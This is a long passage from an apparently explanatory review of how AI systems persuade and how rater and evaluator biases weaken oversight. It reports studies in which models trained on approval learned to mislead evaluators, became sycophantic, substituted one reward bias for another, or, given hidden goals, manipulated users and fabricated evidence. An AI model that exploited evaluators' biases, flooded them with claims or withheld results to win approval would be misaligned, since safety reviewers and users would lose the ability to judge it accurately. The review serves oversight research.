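| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty in 30 cases out of 60, just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The judge's verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, which is no better than if the judge had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

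A developer could use the same approach on a regulator. If 30% of AI systems are safe and the regulator approves any system with at least a 50% chance of being safe, the developer gets the most approvals with a test that every safe system and 3/7 of unsafe systems pass. The regulator could know exactly how lenient the test was and still approve 60% of systems, half of them unsafe.

The prosecutor can't win every case against a rational judge, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief before it, which was 0.3. If the judge convicts in a share *c* of cases, and believes in each of them that the chance of guilt is at least *t*, then *c* × *t* can't exceed 0.3. So *c* is at most 60% when *t* = 0.5, and at most 33% when *t* = 0.9. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a prosecutor who can communicate in other ways, for example by withholding results, does no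 better against a rational judge. This limit doesn't protect a biased judge, and the right presentation might win a conviction every time.

The prosecutor gains because the judge turns a belief into a yes-or-no decision. If the judge only reported a probability of guilt, the reports would average 30% whatever investigation the prosecutor chose. Anchoring, by contrast, seems to affect estimates more than choices. Asking evaluators for probabilities instead of verdicts could therefore reduce the risk from selective investigation but increase the risk from anchors. The reduction would disappear if someone later applied a threshold to the probabilities.

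The example also assumes that the judge knows which investigation took place and sees its result. Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) argues that this is realistic for a court. American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and they will gladly disclose the rest. Medical journals similarly require researchers to register trials before they begin. *Bayesian persuasion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, connects the model with worries about persuasive AI, but someone reading an AI system's argument usually has no record of what the system looked into and left out.

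### When silence gives the speaker away

A sceptical evaluator can sometimes work out what a speaker is hiding. In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, speakers must tell the truth but can withhold some of it. Suppose that AI systems' scores on a safety audit are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that developers can publish their score or keep quiet. If a regulator assumed that quiet developers had an average score of 50, every developer with a higher score would publish. The remaining scores would average 25, so every developer above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only developers with scores of about 0 kept quiet, and the regulator could infer their scores from their silence. Milgrom later surveyed such models in *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008).

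Scepticism works this well only under demanding conditions:

- The regulator can verify any score that a developer publishes.
- The regulator knows that every developer has a score.
- Publishing costs little.
- The regulator knows which scores developers would want to publish, and draws the right conclusion from silence.

Silence is weaker evidence that a system is unsafe if the developer may have nothing conclusive to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces good results but stays silent after bad ones, so buyers can't tell bad results from inconclusive ones. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and a share *q* of tests are inconclusive whether or not the system is safe. Developers announce every conclusive good result and stay silent otherwise. A silent developer's system then has a *q*/(1 + *q*) chance of being safe. That chance is 0 if tests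 are never inconclusive, 17% if a fifth of them are, and 33% if half are. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, studies this reasoning more generally and defines what it means for one evaluator to expect more evidence than another. Evaluators who expect more evidence are more sceptical of an incomplete disclosure.

An evaluator who doesn't know how much evidence exists can reach a badly wrong conclusion without making any mistake in reasoning. Suppose a safe system has a 0.8 probability of passing each of several independent tests, and an unsafe one has a 0.5 probability. A developer reports that a system passed five tests. An evaluator who starts with even odds and thinks these were the only tests should multiply the odds by (0.8/0.5)⁵, or about 10.5, and conclude that the system has a 91% chance of being safe. If the developer ran ten tests and left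 out five failures, an evaluator who knew this would also multiply by (0.2/0.5)⁵, which lowers the chance to about 10%. Everything the developer reported was true, and training in cognitive biases would not have revealed the missing tests.

### Telling exploited bias from selective evidence

A persuasive report may exploit readers' biases, leave out evidence, or do both. To separate these effects, an experimenter can vary the style and the evidence independently. Suppose four similar panels read versions of the same safety report, and the following invented shares of each panel approve the system:

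| | Original style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Results the developer chose | 80% | 72% |
| All results | 46% | 41% |

Changing only the style lowers approval by 5 to 8 points, while adding only the missing results lowers it by 31 to 34 points. In this example, the developer's selection of evidence raised approval much more than the style did, so teaching reviewers to resist polished prose would achieve little.

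A plain rewrite can remove information, since a speaker's choice of words sometimes carries some. Adding results makes a report longer, and length is itself a cue, so the experimenter should keep the versions being compared about equally long. The experimenter also can't tell whether lower approval reflects better judgement without knowing which systems are safe. If that is known, the experimenter can present both safe and unsafe systems in each style, as in the both-sides test.

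The experimenter also needs the missing results. For a safety test, an auditor may find them in the developer's logs, if the auditor can see the logs and trust them to be complete. It is harder to find out what an AI system left out of an argument it composed from what it learned in training, because nobody has a list of the points it could have made.

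## Do capable AI systems persuade by exploiting biases or by supplying information?

In typed conversations, the best AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. They seem to do it mainly by making more factual claims than a person has time to write. There is much less evidence that they rely on anchors, flattering words or other tricks. This is little reassurance, because readers in these experiments mostly couldn't tell good information from bad.

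### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their support again. The experimenters didn't tell participants whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The expert persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

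The table shows how many points each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how many more points the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

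The AI remained more persuasive than the debaters even after they were coached. Forty-three of them returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

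The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the experimenters made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much they had learnt each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell only about half as much.

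This is the best evidence that AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it supplies, but the restriction changed the messages' length, pace and number of claims all at once. The rest of the evidence is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Claim counts predicted persuasion better than word counts did, so padding alone is an unlikely explanation.

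In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6p. An AI system instructed to explain what donations achieve increased it by 21.3p. It isn't clear that information made the difference, because participants also rated the AI higher for stirring their emotions, getting them to make plans and every other way of encouraging donations that the team asked about.

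### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, compared ways of making AI systems persuasive. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Each model received one of eight instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Two methods from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", a long and sympathetic conversation about the listener's own views. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

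If AI systems persuaded mainly by exploiting each reader's weaknesses, the psychological methods and the tailoring should have done better than they did. But the study did not separately test anchors or equivalence framing, so it can't show how much those would add.

The most persuasive systems were also less accurate. The team estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average system made 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive system would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 from the average system.

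The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making more claims, since a system that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the team accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

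### Taking the facts away

If AI systems persuade by supplying facts, they should persuade less without them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts*, which reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and most then talked to an AI system that argued against it. The experimenters changed one feature at a time to see which mattered.

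The AI remained effective when its replies were about half as long, when it was told to inform rather than persuade, and when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons also worked. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, although it could still say the theory was false.

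These results support the idea that content matters, but fit less well with the idea that AI needs a lot of it to persuade. The slowed-down AI in the British study wrote replies about 80% shorter, rather than 50%, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The type of belief may matter too. A believer who has just explained the case for a conspiracy theory gives the AI specific claims to address, so a few relevant facts may be enough. Views on a policy may rest on many smaller considerations, so an AI that can cover more of them would have an advantage.

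### When the AI argues for the false side

In *Just the Facts*, the AI argued against theories that are mostly false. To learn whether information favours the truth, researchers also need to test how well an AI persuades people when it argues for them. The truth advantage is the extent to which an argument for a true claim persuades more than an equally skilled argument for a false one.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked for this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

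A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results, so the AI helped the false side about as much as the true side. In both experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and said they contained more new information.

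The true side had some advantages. With the unguarded model, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on what participants said they would post on social media. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Readers outside an experiment can't count on such a correction, since nobody identifies for them the false claims they have just heard.

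### Why an instruction to be accurate helped

In the third experiment, the team told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories stayed about as persuasive as before, but the effect of its arguments for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6.

Part of the reason is that in about 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, the model argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of what it had been earlier, or about 7.6 points. Together, the two groups average roughly the 4.6 points that the team found (0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.3). On these figures, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the drop, and the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory account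 for the rest. This division is rough because the model may have changed sides on the theories that were hardest to defend.

Even the accurate arguments raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. The model could pick suggestive facts, leave out context and place true statements side by side so that they implied something untrue. Psychologists call this paltering, and checking each claim separately would not reveal it. It is like a developer reporting only the tests that a system passed.

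An accuracy instruction also works only if the model follows it, and the newer models in the fourth experiment behaved very differently from one another. The experimenters allowed all of them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and it lowered belief by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote it in 88 to 97% of theirs, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. They raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The true side's large advantage with GPT-5.2 therefore came from that model's behavior, and participants' ability to spot falsehoods gave it little advantage with the others.

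### Direct tests of manipulation

Few experiments have asked an AI system to exploit people's weaknesses and measured the result. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) reports one in which 233 people consulted one of three AI agents about invented purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option, and instructions to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities. A third agent had the same goal and instructions, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

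On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases with the neutral agent and in about 42% with either manipulative agent. On purchases, they did so about 60% of the time with the manipulative agents and 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. Giving an agent the list of tactics made little difference to people's choices, but it may have made the manipulation easier to spot. On purchases, 29% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the agent had the list, compared with 13% when it didn't.

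The agent without the list of psychological tactics was free to use them anyway, so the study doesn't show that such tactics don't work. The study also had no agent that openly recommended the harmful option and gave reasons for it, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from exploiting weaknesses and how much from ordinary one-sided advice. Participants couldn't look up the products, because the experimenters had made them up and given them no names or brands.

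In an earlier study, from 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan exploited patterns in people's choices without using arguments. They used neural network models of how people learn and choose to train an adversary, a program designed to push someone's choices towards a target pattern. The adversary succeeded in three simple tasks, in which people chose between actions, held back a response or dealt with another player.

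Such games differ greatly from arguments. A player makes many choices from a short list of moves, so the adversary can predict the next one and adjust the game accordingly. A reader of a safety report may give only one verdict, after thousands of words that could have been written in countless ways. The game also contains no claims that the player could check or dispute.

The closest equivalent for arguments comes from a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who trained a model to predict how each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This selection raised the persuasive effect of freely downloadable models by 2.3 points, but that of commercial models by only 0.6. It also led the downloadable models to make more claims and a larger share of inaccurate ones, although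 nobody had asked for either.

### Arguing back less

People may also put up less resistance when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI systems as having fixed positions or no real opinions, so there seemed little point in trying to persuade an AI.

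People who look for objections to a partner's argument also test it for themselves. It makes sense to skip that effort when the partner can't change its mind, but people who skip it lose the protection that testing gives them. A reviewer questioning an AI system about its own safety might accept an answer too easily because arguing with a machine feels pointless.

There are other possible explanations besides Tomaino's. Stanford University (2025) reports that Tormala and Lu also found people more receptive to opposing messages that carried an AI label, but their participants saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. The label also doesn't always matter. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not participants recognised their partner as an AI. The label can't easily explain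 AI's lead over the debaters either, because the experimenters hadn't told participants whom they were talking to. Long, fast replies might still have left participants less opportunity to think of objections.

### Is a flood of claims a way to exploit limited attention?

A typical conversation in the British experiments lasted 14 minutes. At that length, 37 checkable claims come to roughly one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check them all. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, but their data can't distinguish between them.

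A longer list of claims might persuade more because each claim adds a little to the case, as evidence should. It might also be more likely to include the one point that a particular reader finds convincing. If every claim has a 5% chance of being that point, 12 claims will include at least one 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), and 37 claims will include at least one 85% of the time. Or readers might take the number of claims itself as a sign of a strong case. A researcher interviewed in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) similarly suggests that the AI's longer words may have made it sound more authoritative. In that study, the AI wrote eight sentences for every two from a human.

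The cue is the most worrying explanation, but the other two also depend on readers noticing false claims, which participants rarely did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones were. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

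Other findings count against the idea that readers were simply overwhelmed. Attitudes formed without much thought tend to fade faster, but when the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI systems had kept at least as large a share of their effect as human persuaders had. Conspiracy believers also changed their minds when the AI's replies were half as long.

Better experiments would vary the number of claims, their quality and the time available separately. Adding trivial claims to a strong case would show whether the number alone persuades, as it did for students without a personal stake in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment. To test for limited attention, experimenters could show everyone the same claims but give only some people the time and tools to check them. Suppose that going from 12 claims to 37 raises the effect of both the true and the false side from 8 points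 to 13. If time to check brought the false side back down to 8 but left the true side at 13, the added claims would have worked for the false side by exploiting limited attention. If both sides stayed at 13, lack of time would not be the problem, and readers might be unable to judge the claims however long they had.

Until someone runs such an experiment, evaluators can reasonably treat the number of claims in an answer as part of their attack surface, because it appears to affect verdicts whether or not the claims are true. Long answers aren't necessarily manipulative, though. Readers can check factual claims in a way that they can't check an anchor's effect on their judgment, and some of the AI systems in these experiments were more accurate on average than the humans.

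### Why is there so little sign of this outside experiments?

If AI systems persuade better than champions, their influence should be visible somewhere by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that it isn't, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend outside the lab, but stresses that this is hard to measure.

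One explanation is that persuading people is easier than getting them to listen. Participants in these experiments were paid to pay attention, and few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. By that estimate, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which would be a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

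The effects also fade. Among participants in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who talk to the same AI system every day might be influenced more, especially if they come to trust it, but these experiments didn't test that.

The sceptics are probably right that AI persuasion has had little effect on public opinion so far. But the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about how much a single conversation can persuade someone. If one voter in twenty had a conversation like those in the experiments, an effect of 12.9 points on each would move average opinion by about 0.6 points, and an effect of 1.9 points would move it by about 0.1. An ordinary opinion poll couldn't detect either change.

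Raters, safety reviewers and people who judge debates between AI systems read arguments for their job, so an AI system doesn't have to compete for their attention as it does for voters' attention. They also tend to give their verdicts soon after reading, before an argument's effect has had months to fade. Their expertise may help them resist persuasion, but perhaps not by much. In the British experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

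## Does training on human approval teach models to exploit raters' biases?

Training on human approval can teach models to exploit raters' biases, even if nobody intends it. The training reinforces whatever raters approve of, so if they consistently prefer polished answers, a model will learn to polish its answers even when that makes them worse. The mathematics is simple, and at least one widely used chatbot has shown the problem. It is less clear how often ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing, because the best-known experiment had serious faults.

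### From a rater's choice to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score so that the scores predict those choices.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

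The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer wins more often as its lead in score grows. β describes how consistent the raters are. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is very large, they nearly always pick the answer with the higher score.

Nothing in the formula guarantees that the score measures quality. Suppose raters respond to an answer's quality, *q*, and also to its polish, *s*:

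P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(*q*(A) − *q*(B) + *s*(A) − *s*(B)))

Suppose β is 1, and answer A is 0.3 worse than B in quality but 0.8 better in polish. A's net advantage is 0.5, and logistic(0.5) is about 0.62, so raters choose the worse answer in about 62% of comparisons. With equal polish, they would choose it in about 43%. A reward model fitted to these choices cannot separate quality from polish, so it scores A 0.5 higher than B. Adding more raters would not help, because they share the bias.

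A reward model can also pick up a bias that its raters don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The team then used an AI system to rewrite other answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In these pairs, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's (0.36). One possible reason is that lists and technical terms often accompany better content in ordinary data, so the reward model learns to reward the features themselves. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds biases even in state-of-the-art reward models, including a preference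 for the phrasing of particular families of AI models.

### Why optimisation magnifies a small preference

A model trained on a 62% preference for the polished answer may write it far more than 62% of the time. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Under the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(*w* × the difference in score), where *w* is the strength of the optimisation. The table applies this formula to the two answers above, for models that start out writing the polished one 50% and 1% of the time.

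| Strength of optimisation (*w*) | Polished answers, from 50% | Polished answers, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 92% | 11% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and those answers score highly partly because they are polished. This doesn't require the model to understand how raters think or to intend to mislead them.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the same mechanism for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that optimisation makes such answers more common when they are over-represented among high-scoring answers. To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average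 score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the number of replies to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

So optimisation also magnifies the qualities that the scores correctly reward. If the model in the example could write an answer as plain as B but 1 point better, that answer would outscore the polished one, and training would favour it. Polish does the most damage when the model can't easily improve its answers, or when the reward model fails to detect the improvement.

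### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the work was correct. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program.

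| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers passed, before training | Wrong answers passed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

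Correctness barely changed. The evaluators put in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the story experiments had left the model little to learn except persuasion. The reward model was never given the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained received a shortened story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases lacked text needed to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the model ended up giving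 the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the version with the general reward model, but used a newer model, let it reason before answering and supplied the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern had also depended on other details of the set-up.

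Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because people with little time don't read everything either. That reasonably justifies using a reward model that can't see the story, but it is a weaker reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer, which few developers would do on purpose.

Nobody has repeated the human measurements, so they still stand. They show that training on approval can make a model's errors more convincing when the model can't find the right answer and its scorer can't check, but not that ordinary RLHF does this. The programming result is less weakened, although the code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs.

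In the corrected experiment, Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge the new model's answers, so the 28% it still got wrong could be unusually convincing. Suppose evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after, as in the original experiment. With the corrected accuracy figures, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall from about 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702), even though evaluators would be worse at catching each error.

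### The 2025 sycophancy rollback

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

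OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

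OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' reaction over the testers'. Because users' approval had helped to train the model, a trial that measured approval again was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

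This is an early account by the company responsible, and several changes went into the update at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It does fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. If so, hired raters who judge other people's conversations would be a somewhat safer source of feedback than users.

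### How well do raters know their own choices?

The formulas above treat a choice as a measurement of a settled preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with a method from research on "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly swap what a person has chosen. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants did not report a problem in 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86 to 94%).

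In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so some memory of it had survived. In 21%, the explanation drew on the swapped text, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either answer. The page also showed a single answer with no label, whereas many rating forms keep both on screen. People made their original choices before the swap, so the experiment did not test whether those choices were sound, and its results do not show that 91% of ratings are arbitrary.

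The study suggests that a rater's written reasons are a poor check on the rating. Participants also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Wu also found that developers could easily overlook bad labels. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels in a training set lowered a small reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers required swapping about 16% of the labels, compared with about 33% for a larger model. Swaps did far more damage on close calls than on clear cases. However, none of the swaps, random or targeted, imitated a specific bias such as a preference for polished answers.

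### Lowering β for suspect choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving less weight to choices that look biased. Ordinarily β is the same for every comparison. In their method, an AI system reads the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability, *D*, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets its own β:

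β = logistic(*k*(θ − *D*))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, *k* was 30 and θ was 0.4. With these settings, a choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and one with *D* = 0.6 gets 0.002, so the method comes close to simply keeping or discarding each choice.

The team tested it on about 29,000 multiple-choice problems designed to trigger 29 biases. They reduced each problem to a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these labels with β fixed at 1 chose the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a model without this training. The model trained with the adjusted β chose it 67.6% of the time, and its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

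Fixing β at a lower value did not help because it cannot change which answer scores higher. If the biased answer wins three out of four comparisons, its fitted score is higher by ln(3)/β, which is positive for any positive β. The adjusted method can reverse the order because it uses a separate β for each choice. In this example, the correct answer scores higher if the β for choosing it is more than three times the β for choosing the biased answer.

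Most of the improvement therefore comes from the detector, not the raters. In one version of the experiment, the simulated raters chose each answer equally often, so their labels gave no information about which was right. Accuracy still rose from 47.9% with a fixed β to 82.7% with an adjusted one. It improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the detector recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. In a smaller experiment, lowering β whenever the question looked likely to trigger a bias, regardless of what the rater chose, had no effect.

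Horter and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the detector, and that letting an AI system overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. The method could still be worthwhile where AI systems spot errors that raters miss. But a detector may share the raters' weaknesses or have worse ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI evaluators preferred the more flattering of two answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Horter and colleagues' experiments also included no real raters, and open-ended questions seldom have one plainly correct answer and another that plainly results from a known bias.

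### Subtracting a bias, and where the pressure goes next

A low β also misdescribes biased raters, because it represents inconsistency, and the raters who liked polish in the earlier example were as consistent as any others. If a developer distrusted all their choices and halved β, the same 62% would imply a score gap of 1.0 instead of 0.5, still in favour of the worse answer. A better description keeps β at 1 and adds a separate term for polish. Subtracting the 0.8 due to polish from the 0.5 gap leaves −0.3, the true difference in quality.

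Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers, adjusts its ratings for style by including length, headers, bold text and lists as separate variables in its Bradley–Terry regression. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emotional tone and emoji, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. This method can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. It can also overcorrect, since a longer answer may deserve some of the votes that the regression attributes to its length.

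Arena's correction adjusts a ranking, but a model can respond to a correction applied during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small model with a penalty for long answers. Answers shrank from an average of 204 tokens (word fragments) to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The team's explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging and that reward models favour answers that sound confident. Accuracy might also have fallen for some other reason, but either way, a developer who checked only the length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

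Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of existing answers can reliably show whether a remedy has removed a bias or only replaced it with another. They recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward, then measuring whether its new answers are actually better and whether their length, confidence or sycophancy has changed. They also recommend repeating this with at least two different starting models. None of the 30 published studies of remedies that they surveyed reported enough to meet this standard. Horter and colleagues' main experiment would not settle the question either, because their model answered only with the letter A or B and so could not become wordier, more confident or more flattering.

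## What happens when evaluators see the system's answer before they judge?

Evaluators who see an AI system's answer first tend to agree with it, and trying to check the answer can make them more confident in it even when it is wrong. Agreeing is often sensible, because the system may well have more knowledge than they do. But people seldom learn which answers were wrong, and without that feedback they trust a bad system about as much as a good one.

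### Bias or sensible deference?

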